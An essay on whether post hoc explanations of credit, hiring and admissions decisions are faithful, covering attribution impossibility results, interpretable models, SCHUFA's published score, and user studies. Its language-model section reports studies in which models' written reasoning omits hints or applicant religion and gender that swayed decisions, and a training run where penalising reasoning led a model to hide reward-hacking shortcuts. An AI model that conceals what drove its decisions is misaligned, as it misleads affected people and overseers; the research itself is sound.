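A developer looking for a bug wants the most revealing explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the applicant cannot use against it. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this difference in interests defeats the purpose of post hoc explanations. Under the law, an explanation is supposed to be true. But a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so the bank can choose among many plausible explanations.

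Bordt and colleagues illustrate this freedom by running four methods on one model's prediction for one person in the Adult-Income data, a standard test set. The model used twelve features. The main version of SHAP assigned a large share of the responsibility to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals assigned the largest share to the ninth. A single case cannot show how often methods disagree, although their supplement contains others. Counterfactual explanations allow even more choice, since each applicant in the German loan data had more than 100 of them under a common type of model.

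Two models that perform equally well can also give different explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a simple linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their explanations could differ even when they agreed about a patient. In the German loan data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

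In their most troubling example, the SHAP explanations of a breast cancer model that was 96 percent accurate were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. Someone who saw only the explanation might not be able to tell whether the model had learned anything. Other researchers have shown that a provider can deliberately make explanations look innocent when the model's behaviour is not.

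Bordt and colleagues argue that having an independent examiner check these explanations would not help. The examiner would need to be able to run the model on cases of their choice, and with that access it is better to ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing its decisions about different groups. This is good advice for a regulator, but a refused applicant cannot run the model, so somebody still has to tell them something about their own case.

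If a regulator fixed the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group in advance, the bank could no longer pick the most convenient explanation after seeing who had complained. But the bank would still choose the model, and Bordt and colleagues see no objective basis for preferring one explanation method to another.

Some statements about a decision can be tested even though the decision has no single true reason. Running the model once without the debts would show whether "With no open debts, you would have scored 60" is true, but "Debts were the main reason" can't be tested until someone defines "main." A letter made up of testable statements would leave the lender less room to mislead.

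### What an attribution does not imply

Many people would take a negative attribution for credit history to mean that a longer history would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can fail. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. One, which they call completeness, is that the attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of the comparison group:

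Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φⱼ is the attribution of feature j, f(x) is the applicant's score, and E[f(X)] is the comparison group's average. The other property, linearity, means that when features do not interact, each gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties.

A small change to the invented lender's formula shows how the inference fails. The applicant has five years of credit history, and the comparison applicant has nine.

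| Years of credit history | Points under the original rule | Points under an altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 18 | 18 |

The attribution is 10 − 18 = −8 under both rules, even though another year of history adds two points under the original rule and subtracts two under the altered one. The attribution therefore doesn't show which rule the lender uses.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone must use the attribution alone to tell whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases slightly. Let p be their guaranteed chance of recognising a rising score, and q their guaranteed chance of recognising a falling one. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives p + q = 1, and no rule that uses only a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher sum. The same limit applies to telling whether small changes in the feature affect the score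 at all.

The proof requires the comparison group to include cases outside the range of small changes in question, such as the nine-year applicant here. It also requires the model to belong to a class flexible enough to bend in between, as reasonably sized neural networks are. A weighted sum cannot bend, so an applicant who knows that the lender uses one can divide eight points by four years and correctly conclude that each year is worth two.

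The theorem is about guarantees, so it does not show that attributions usually mislead. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They propose defining the question precisely and then running the model many times with the feature changed.

Gradients avoid this failure for very small changes, but people rarely make them. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate this with an insect that has six legs and four wings. Someone who hears that it has only three wings will probably still think it is a bee that has lost one. If they hear that it has two, they may decide it is a fly, so no single number for the importance of wings describes both reactions.

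The −8 is still a correct comparison with the nine-year applicant, so the theorem is a stronger objection to using attributions as advice than to using them to explain the refusal. In practice the two uses are hard to separate, because a person who reads "short credit history" in a letter will naturally think about lengthening it.

### Credit for features that played no part

A related criticism is that SHAP can assign importance to features that had nothing to do with the decision. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. A set is minimal if removing any of its facts would end the guarantee.

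One of their examples can be restated as a loan rule. A lender asks whether applicants are existing customers, whether they have always paid on time, and whether they have a guarantor. It judges existing customers only by their payment record and new customers only by whether they have a guarantor. An existing customer who has a guarantor but has missed a payment is refused. Being an existing customer and having missed a payment are together enough to guarantee refusal. No other minimal set of facts about the applicant guarantees it, so the guarantor is irrelevant.

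If all eight combinations of answers are equally likely, the lender approves half of them, so the three attributions must add up to −0.5. Shapley's rule gives −0.375 for the missed payment, −0.25 for being an existing customer, and +0.125 for the guarantor, even though the guarantor is irrelevant to this refusal. The opposite error occurs if the same customer has no guarantor. Being an existing customer then gets exactly zero, although it still belongs to a minimal set of answers that guarantees refusal.

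*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a small decision tree in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of features. In Huang and Marques-Silva's tests, the SHAP software, which approximates Shapley values, almost never produced the same ranking as the exact values.

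These results assume that each feature has two values and that all combinations are equally likely, which is not how real applicants are distributed. They also depend on the chosen definition of relevance. The +0.125 correctly reflects that guarantors help on average across new and existing customers, but this customer was refused under a rule that never considers guarantors, so a letter that mentioned one would mislead them. It is unclear how often such cases arise in real credit models.

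### What the recipient can learn

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, most recently revised on 30 November 2026) examines what someone can conclude from an explanation even when the lender has calculated it perfectly. The paper assumes that the person knows their own score and what kind of model produced it. Many models of that kind would give the same score, so the paper defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other people that the score alone left possible.

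For a weighted sum, the score and the weights determine the whole formula, so an explanation that gives the weights is as informative as possible. But if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, a refused person's SHAP values give no information about how the lender treats any finite group of other applicants. Whatever scores those applicants might get, with probability one some tree produces them and still gives the refused person the same score and SHAP values. The values become informative again if the tree's depth is limited.

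Counterfactuals have the same weakness. If the lender's model can be arbitrarily complex, "an income of 4,000 euros would have been enough" leaves open that the lender might still refuse someone who earns 4,100. The statement becomes informative if the lender guarantees that no smaller change would have worked, or if the model's output cannot change abruptly.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with information about how stable the model is. Their results suggest that one practical way to do this is to state a rule without exceptions, since such a rule is informative even for trees of any depth. The invented lender could write, "We approve everyone who earns at least 4,000 euros, has no more than two debts and has at least five years of credit history." This is true under its formula, and if it were false, one refused applicant who met all three conditions would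 be enough to show it.

The definition is demanding because it counts only what a person learns about other cases. An applicant who wants to borrow exactly 4,000 euros can use the counterfactual even if it gives no information about a loan of 4,100, as long as the lender honors it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features rise and fall together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at once. If high earners also pay high rents, for example, a lender could have two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on rent. A ranking faithful to each model will change when the lender switches between them. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features tied. A version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirms it.

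This matters less for a single refusal, because the lender used only one of the models on the applicant and a ranking can be faithful to that model. It becomes a problem if the applicant spends a year improving the top-ranked feature and the lender retrains its model in the meantime, since the new model may give that feature less weight.

### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019, arguing that institutions should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. A post hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two always matched, the institution could use the simpler one for its decisions, but if they sometimes differ, the explanation is wrong about some people.

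Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, develop this argument with an imaginary law school that admits applicants based on their college grades and entrance test scores. A neural network draws a curved boundary between admitted and rejected applicants, and a straight line approximates this boundary. The line is accurate for average applicants, but someone with a very high test score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of 3.0 was enough, when the network requires about 3.4.

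The school could fit a new line for each applicant, as LIME does. Two applicants who compare their letters may then find that the rule given to one predicts the wrong result for the other. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design". They compare this to a court clerk who notices that every prisoner granted parole that morning had earned a school diploma in prison, and tells a refused prisoner that the missing diploma was the reason.

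The comparison with the clerk is somewhat unfair because the clerk only looks for a pattern in past rulings, while LIME changes the inputs and reruns the model. If the model ignored diplomas, changing that input would not affect the output, so LIME should give it a weight near zero. The law school example is stronger because the error comes from simplification, which every approximation involves.

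Babic and Cohen also answer the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who holds that a bank can justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, even if it was not the actual one. They imagine two navy pilots flying one behind the other. The pilot in front might slow down because of cloud or because the gap between the planes has grown. Both are good reasons, but the pilot behind needs the real one to predict what will happen next time. Applicants who plan to reapply need the bank's real reason for the same purpose.

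Appeal courts accept a judge's stated reasons partly because nobody can expect judges to know all their motives. An institution that chooses an interpretable model can know exactly how it reached a result, so Babic and Cohen saw no reason to extend the same tolerance to algorithms. In their 2026 article with Savulescu, however, they rely on the comparison with appeal judges and give justification priority over explanation. The pilots are still a good objection to that later view, at least where people need to plan.

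Even in 2023 their proposal still allowed opaque models. Institutions would use an interpretable model by default and an opaque one only with evidence that it suits the task better. For organ allocation and criminal justice, they would accept a loss of accuracy, perhaps a large one, to keep a model interpretable.

### How much accuracy it costs

In theory, restricting developers to interpretable models can reduce the best accuracy available but never improve it. In the invented law school data, the straight line misclassified 9 of 150 applicants, and the neural network misclassified 6. These figures illustrate the possible loss of accuracy but are not evidence about real decisions.

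On tabular data, where each column is a meaningful feature such as income, Rudin's review found that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones once developers have prepared the data properly. In the best-known example, a model with three rules predicted reoffending in Broward County, Florida, as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts. Rudin expects such results because, when many different models perform about equally well on a task, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

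These comparisons are several years old, and results from one county's records may not hold at a particular bank. But a lender can run the same test on its own data. If the opaque model makes 80 mistakes per thousand loans and the best interpretable one makes 82, the lender will find it hard to justify the opaque model on accuracy. If the interpretable model makes 120, requiring it would mean that more people get loans they cannot repay or are refused loans they would have repaid.

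Decisions based on images or text are harder to explain. A model that reads scans or documents may have millions of inputs, and a single pixel means nothing to a person, so even a simple formula with one weight per pixel would be unreadable. Babic and Cohen accept that it can be difficult to build an interpretable model that matches the best opaque one for such tasks. Post hoc methods don't help much, since Krishna and colleagues found some of the most severe disagreement between them on text. A lender that used a neural network to read applicants' bank statements would face this problem even if it calculated the final score by adding up a few numbers.

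### SCHUFA's published score

SCHUFA, the German credit agency, uses an interpretable model on a very large scale. Its new score, introduced on 17 March 2026, has twelve published criteria. vzbv notes that the agency holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, and that opening a bank account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly triggers a credit check. SCHUFA is a private company, but Huertas (2026) writes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that it has "quasi-regulatory influence" over access to credit.

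*Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that consumers can see their score and the criteria behind it in an app or online, and can even calculate the score themselves. This explanation is faithful in the strictest sense because the published points are the calculation, so methods such as LIME or SHAP are not needed. SCHUFA says that age, origin, gender and name do not affect the score (Biallo, 2026). Anyone can compare that statement with the published list, although a permitted criterion can still act as a proxy for an excluded one, as length of credit history may do for age.

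The switch is also some evidence about accuracy. The agency's customers pay for reliable predictions, and it evidently considered its score good enough to sell after drastically cutting the inputs. A published comparison of error rates would be stronger evidence, but the switch makes it harder for other lenders to argue that a readable score is commercially impossible.

The new score may not fully explain a refusal, for two reasons. Many of SCHUFA's business customers have not yet switched to it, so someone who adds up their points may be checking a score that the lender never used. A bank that does use the new score can also combine it with its own information about the applicant, and then even a full explanation of the score would explain only part of the decision.

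The change in scoring logic was hard to accept even though the points were readable. In a parliamentary question printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher*, members of the party Die Linke cited reports that the new logic had shifted people's ratings. A person can calculate the points they have and the points they lack without learning why the agency now counts something differently.

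### What a readable model leaves unexplained

The invented lender's formula has the same limits. It shows that each open debt lowers the score by five points, but it does not show which past borrowers that figure came from or whether the debts in the file exist. It also does not justify the threshold of 60. With an interpretable model, people can argue about these other matters knowing what produced the score.

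It also leaves open why the lender uses this model and not another. Rudin's argument that a simple model probably exists depends on there being many models of similar accuracy, which is to say on predictive multiplicity. Several of them may be simple, and they need not agree about a given person. Suppose that this formula predicted repayment just as well:

score = 39 + 6 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 1 × open debts + 1 × years of credit history

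The average applicant would score 39 + 21 − 1 + 9 = 68, as before. The refused applicant would score 39 + 18 − 2 + 5 = 60 and get the loan. Both formulas are easy to read, and a faithful explanation of the first would not show that the second exists.

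## When a language model states its own reasons

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model, gives it each applicant's file and asks whether to grant the loan. Unlike with the formula, anyone can then ask the model why it gave that answer. The reply often reads like a careful loan officer's: two open debts are a lot on 3,000 euros a month, and five years of credit history is short. Employers can do the same with CVs, and public agencies with draft decisions.

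### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can also be asked to explain its answer afterwards. A language model produces text piece by piece and computes each piece from all the text before it, so an explanation can help cause the decision only if it comes before the answer. If an employee typed in "refused" and asked for the reasons, the model could explain that decision as fluently as one of its own.

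Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may still not be faithful. The whole file, including the applicant's name, is still part of the input when the model produces the answer. The name could affect the answer directly. It could also affect the reasoning, so that the model describes two debts as a serious burden for one applicant and a manageable one for another. The reasoning would then lead to the decision but omit the influence of the name.

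There is still a good case for accepting these accounts. A refusal letter may give only "recent change of address" as a reason, but a borrower can ask a language model why moving matters and whether savings would have helped. The answer can quote the clause of the lender's policy and the line of the bank statement that support it, and a person can look up both. Loan officers don't know all their own motives either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) also mentions an argument that on complex enough tasks a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer, which would make that reasoning worth monitoring. The paper adds that necessary reasoning can still be incomplete. Weighing three figures about a borrower is probably not complex enough for the argument to apply.

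### The hint experiments

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with prompts that biased them toward a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). In another, the person asking suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The team reviewed 426 written explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

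Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on newer models that reason at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the hint appeared in the model's reasoning. It appeared in 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

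How often a model acknowledges what influenced its answer depends heavily on the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If loan decisions followed that pattern, the model's stated reasoning would usually mention a misleading remark in the file but omit a postcode that helped predict default.

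*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is partly right, because every explanation leaves something out and the steps it does give may be real. But a refused applicant wants to know what made the difference, and in these experiments the hint did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, where researchers had planted nothing. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument for each.

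### Changing one detail of an application

Arcuschin and colleagues brought this kind of test to job interviews, loans and university admissions. They used seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes details that might sway a decision, such as gender or tone.
2. It writes two versions of each application that are meant to differ only in that detail.
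3. The model under test reasons in writing and decides on both versions.
4. Where the two decisions differ, another model checks whether the reasoning cites the detail as a justification.
5. The detail counts as an unmentioned influence if it shifts decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and the reasoning cites it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

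The loan test used 2,500 synthetic applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with identical finances 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them with a minority religion rather than a majority one. In one pair, its reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points without stating this preference. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

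An effect of 3.7 points means a net 37 loans per thousand applications, a difference no one could see from a single letter. The study may understate the problem, because it counts a dismissal as a mention. A model that wrote that religion was "not a factor" would pass the check even if religion had changed the decision. This matters most for Grok 4.1 Fast, which often brought up applicants' backgrounds and in loan cases called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a statement, if false, is worse for the applicant than no mention at all. The study could also overstate the problem, because some edits may have changed more than the intended detail, although the team discarded 42 percent of its candidate details for that reason. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and the newer models' rates could be better or worse.

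Training a model to reason may not help much. On the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unmentioned influences in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in a related model without that training. The large improvement that Chua and Evans measured with planted cues may therefore not carry over to realistic applications.

A model's pay estimates can also differ by gender when the tone of its rationales shows little sign of it. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five older models 2,484 résumés in versions that differed in the candidate's apparent gender and ethnicity. Every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. Part of this difference came from descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which also varied between the versions. When the team kept those words the same,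 a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. But they rarely had a significant effect on how warm or assertive the adjectives in the written rationale were.

Telling a model to ignore a detail does not reliably stop that detail from affecting its decision. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tested hiring decisions in Japanese companies, five models still favoured women after being explicitly told to ignore the candidate's name and gender.

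### Training a model to give acceptable reasons

A lender that dislikes the model's reasoning might go further and penalise the model in training whenever that reasoning mentions, say, a postcode. A penalty of this kind can make a model disclose less. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a high score without doing the task as intended, had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google published the finding alongside Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a post about one of its newest models.

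*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report, which found that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them not mentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them not mentioned. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

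The run was small, was not part of any production model, and did not involve decisions about people. But the mechanism is general, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, and a model can avoid a penalty on certain words by dropping them without changing its behaviour. The lender's letters would stop mentioning postcodes even though postcodes still affected its decisions, and applicants would lose their only clue that this was happening.

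It would be safer to reward a model for statements that match a test of what influenced it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) scores models in this way. The model receives a question and some outside information, answers the question, and then lists which pieces of information it relied on. It makes an omission error if it leaves out a piece that influenced the answer, and a false attribution error if it lists one that didn't. A model scores 0.50 whether it always lists everything or never lists anything, so staying silent brings no advantage. The paper reports that counterfactual training makes these statements more accurate. To use this method, the lender would work out for many files whether the postcode changed the decision, then train the model on the results.

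### Language models as narrators

A language model can also explain a decision it did not make. For example, a separate model scores an applicant, SHAP calculates the attributions, and the language model turns them into a letter. A reviewer can then check the letter against the attributions.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models in this role on 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school places. Each language model received the person's details and the three largest attributions. All five reported at least 90 percent of the feature values correctly, but they differed widely on whether a feature had counted for or against the person.

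| Language model | Direction correct, German loan data | Direction correct, all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

Most of the errors made the explanation more believable. In 86 percent of them, the letter presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In the German data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never got this right. An applicant who believed the letter might open an account without improving their chances. GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the facts, telling employees who had outside job offers that they had "had limited external offers".

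These errors can affect some groups more than others even when the attributions are correct. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, and more women than men were in that range. As a result, it gave the right direction for the most important feature to 70 percent of men but only 37 percent of women.

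The two most accurate models showed no such differences in accuracy between groups. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given applicants' race, its letters told 38 percent of non-white law school applicants, and 12 percent of white ones, that characteristics such as race had played no role. The letters were limited to 250 words, and those with this disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other features. The disclaimers were also less reassuring than they sound, because a scoring model that never receives race can still rely on proxies for it. Withholding race from the language model largely removed them.

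Software can catch many of these mistakes. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a program extracts details such as each feature's rank and value from the letter, compares them with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch. This doesn't check any explanation the letter adds to the numbers. The invented lender's table might show −8 for credit history, and a letter could add that a short history suggests a lack of commitment. The number would match, although nothing in the formula concerns commitment. A letter that passes every check also still has SHAP's weaknesses, including its dependence on the comparison applicant.

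Counterfactuals need less narration, because "an income of 4,000 euros would have been enough" is already plain language. If a language model made the decision, it can also propose the counterfactual, and the lender can test the proposal by giving the model the changed file. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this test. The lender should run it because earlier work cited by Arcuschin and colleagues found that language models often propose changes that are larger than necessary or too small to alter the decision.

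### When a checkable justification is enough

Some philosophers would accept a sound justification in place of a causal explanation. If a language model cites a rule and the facts that fall under it, and both are correct, it may seem unimportant whether that rule and those facts produced the decision.

Someone has to check a model's stated reasons, though. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile, and say what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. In a pilot, about 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the item. For complaints that were true, Rastogi added the missing fact to the profile and asked again. In one of three runs, this moved the choice to the rejected option more often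 than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The other two runs did not establish the effect. A borrower whose letter cites a missing payslip could therefore show that the payslip was in the file, but if it really was missing, sending it might not change the decision.

A justification can be checked and found accurate, yet still fail to reveal what caused the decision. In the pair of loan applications that differed only in religion, both applicants could have confirmed their debt-to-income ratio, and each set of reasons would have looked acceptable by itself.

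How much this matters depends on how much discretion the rule leaves. Suppose the lender refuses everyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of their income, and an applicant's come to 45 percent. The refusal follows from the rule whatever else influenced the model, so the applicant only has to check the figure and the rule. But if the policy asks whether the debts are "manageable", the same facts can support either answer, and the applicant needs to know what led the model to refuse. The model's own account is weak evidence of that. The lender can get better evidence by rerunning the file with the name or religion changed, several times because identical requests can produce different answers. It could also return to deciding by formula and have the language model write only the letter. Anyone with the formula could then check the letter against it.

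## What people understand and do with explanations

A letter that matches the lender's formula exactly still informs applicants only if they can follow it, and researchers seldom check whether people can. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21 percent included any test on users. In most of the existing user studies, participants imagined being refused or judged someone else's refusal.

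### Lawyers judge a credit refusal

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether the output of common explanation methods would satisfy the GDPR. The team contacted about thirty specialists, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. Each expert played the in-house legal adviser of a fictional bank, whose model the team had trained on real German credit records. The experts judged explanations for two refused customers, one whom the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one whom it had rated wrongly. Each expert saw global SHAP and two of the three other methods.

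| Output | Experts | Main complaint | Enough to contest the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP: a chart of how much each feature matters on average | 9 | Contains nothing about this customer | No |
| Local SHAP: charts of what each feature added to this customer's score | 8 | Hard to read, too little detail on single features | Evenly split |
| DiCE: two altered versions of the customer who would have got the loan | 6 | Unclear to an average customer | Yes, by a small majority |
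| LORE: one rule behind the refusal and one that leads to approval | 4 | Unclear what any other change would do | No or undecided |

The team could not say that any of the four complied with the GDPR. For the experts, compliance depended largely on whether the customer could use the explanation to exercise their rights. One thought DiCE would please customers who wanted to reapply and had been told how, but said it didn't help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Another, a specialist in this area of law, found local SHAP "too difficult for me". Whether the model had been right about the customer made little difference to the experts' verdicts.

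The experts repeatedly asked for a plain written account alongside the charts and tables. They also wanted to know what values of the decisive features would have been good enough, and how changes other than the one shown would affect the decision. For the invented lender's applicant, one such change is clearing a single debt and earning 500 euros more.

In the questionnaire, the experts who compared the methods preferred local explanations to global ones. Two of the six interviewees then argued for having both, and one of them wanted the global explanation first. Participants complained that the global chart left out the customer and that the local outputs left out how the system worked, which explains the wish for both. State and colleagues recommend the combination, but they base this on very few opinions and warn that some of their questions may have been leading. They also told participants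 to assume that the bank was honest.

### What people ask for

Lawyers may not want to know the same things as the people a decision affects. Schmude and colleagues counted the questions that 24 participants asked before voting on a system. Half the participants, all job seekers or employment counsellors, considered a program for rating job seekers' prospects. The program would have affected people like them, but Austria never put it into use and the vote was hypothetical.

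Across both systems, participants asked 187 questions about technical specifications, 89 about how people would use the system, 69 about its background and 43 about its data. Many of the technical questions came up only after the interviewer handed out a list of questions compiled from AI practitioners, so the first figure overstates participants' technical curiosity. Without the list, people asked what the program was for, which features it used and why, and whether a counsellor could still have a proper conversation with a job seeker. One asked whether there was a right of appeal.

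Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, heard similar questions about loans. They showed 19 people in a British city hypothetical refusals by computer, covering loans, promotions, car insurance, airline seats and frozen bank accounts, and asked them to think aloud. One participant read that an applicant's existing debts had counted for minus 7 and could not see why the number was so large. Another, shown exact figures, said "I don't know why the cut-off is like that." The invented lender's applicant could say the same about the five points per debt and the threshold of 60, even after seeing the whole formula.

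Some participants objected to any prediction based on other people, and no amount of detail about the calculation would answer that objection. Others accepted a refusal if the explanation gave the applicant a realistic way to change the result, but thought a refusal was undeserved if it was based on something the applicant couldn't control.

Feature lists and counterfactuals answer only some of these questions.

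| What people asked | Do the standard methods answer it? | What the invented lender could say |
|---|---|---|
| Which features does it use? | Yes, a feature list does | Income, open debts and credit history |
| What could I have done differently? | A counterfactual does, if the change is feasible | With no open debts, you would have scored 60 |
| Why does a debt count for so much? | No | Past borrowers with more debts repaid less often |
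| What is the system for? | No | To reduce losses from unpaid loans |
| Who can correct a mistake? | No | The team that reviews refusals |

Kolářová and Schmude attribute the gap to people seeing such systems as acting on behalf of the institution behind them. People therefore ask what the institution wants and whether it is right. Kolářová and Schmude cite a project in which people affected by a food donation system helped choose its priorities and became more willing to accept decisions that sent the food elsewhere. That result may be due as much to having had a say as to any explanation.

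### Feeling informed and being informed

Researchers can test whether an explanation has taught people anything by asking them to predict what the system will do next. Warren and colleagues did this with 127 volunteers and a simulated app that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. In the first phase, participants guessed the app's verdict on various people and then saw the right answer. One group also read counterfactuals (for example, John would have been under the limit with three drinks instead of five), another read causes (John was over the limit because he had five drinks), and a third read only the verdict. In the second phase, everyone predicted new verdicts without help.

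Counterfactuals led to better predictions than the bare verdict, but not better than causal explanations. Participants still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. The comparison with causal explanations offers only limited support for American refusal letters, because those explanations gave the number of drinks, while a letter that says only "open debts" is less specific. Participants also learned more about features with distinct categories, such as a full or empty stomach, than about continuous ones, such as weight. Many of the features that matter in lending, including income, are continuous.

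In a newer experiment, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026, *Improving understanding and trust in AI*) had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of an AI. Participants received either no explanation, a list of how much each feature mattered, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range of values. For a loan, a counterfactual with a range might say that any income from 4,000 to 6,000 euros would have been enough. None of the explanations made a significant difference to how well participants could later guess what the AI would predict for other houses.

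People who saw ranges estimated the true prices better than people who saw no explanation, and they let the AI decide more often. Participants could see the AI's price while estimating, so those who saw ranges may simply have followed it more closely. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so Röber and colleagues' own tests don't support their claim that ranges are clearly superior.

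People can be as satisfied with a program that gives empty explanations as with one that gives informative ones. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 Americans to choose the best age for someone to start drawing a state pension. A third practised without explanations. Another third got empty ones, for instance that starting at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. The rest got informative ones, for instance that the person would live long and should start later to get higher monthly payments. In a later test, the group given informative explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.9 for those given none. The two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the program.

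Nobody in this experiment had been refused anything, but lenders could easily write such explanations. For example, "Your income, debts and credit history together did not reach the required score" sounds informative, but an applicant would learn almost nothing from it.

Shymanski and colleagues also describe earlier work in which empty explanations made a program recommending healthy choices seem as trustworthy as real ones did. In other studies, empty explanations helped only when people thought a human had written them. Findings on whether real explanations increase trust also conflict. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations increased trust in an optimisation tool whether they consisted of rules, pictures or text. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised the trust people reported,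 and they lowered it for the most accurate system.

The evidence on counterfactuals also conflicts. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites one study in which counterfactuals increased people's satisfaction and trust but did not improve their predictions, and another in which counterfactuals improved predictions but did not reliably raise confidence or trust. In the loan task of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants assessed other people's applications. Those given counterfactuals reported understanding the explanations less well than those given feature-based ones, although six participants found the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read. The tasks differ too much to justify a general ranking of the two formats.

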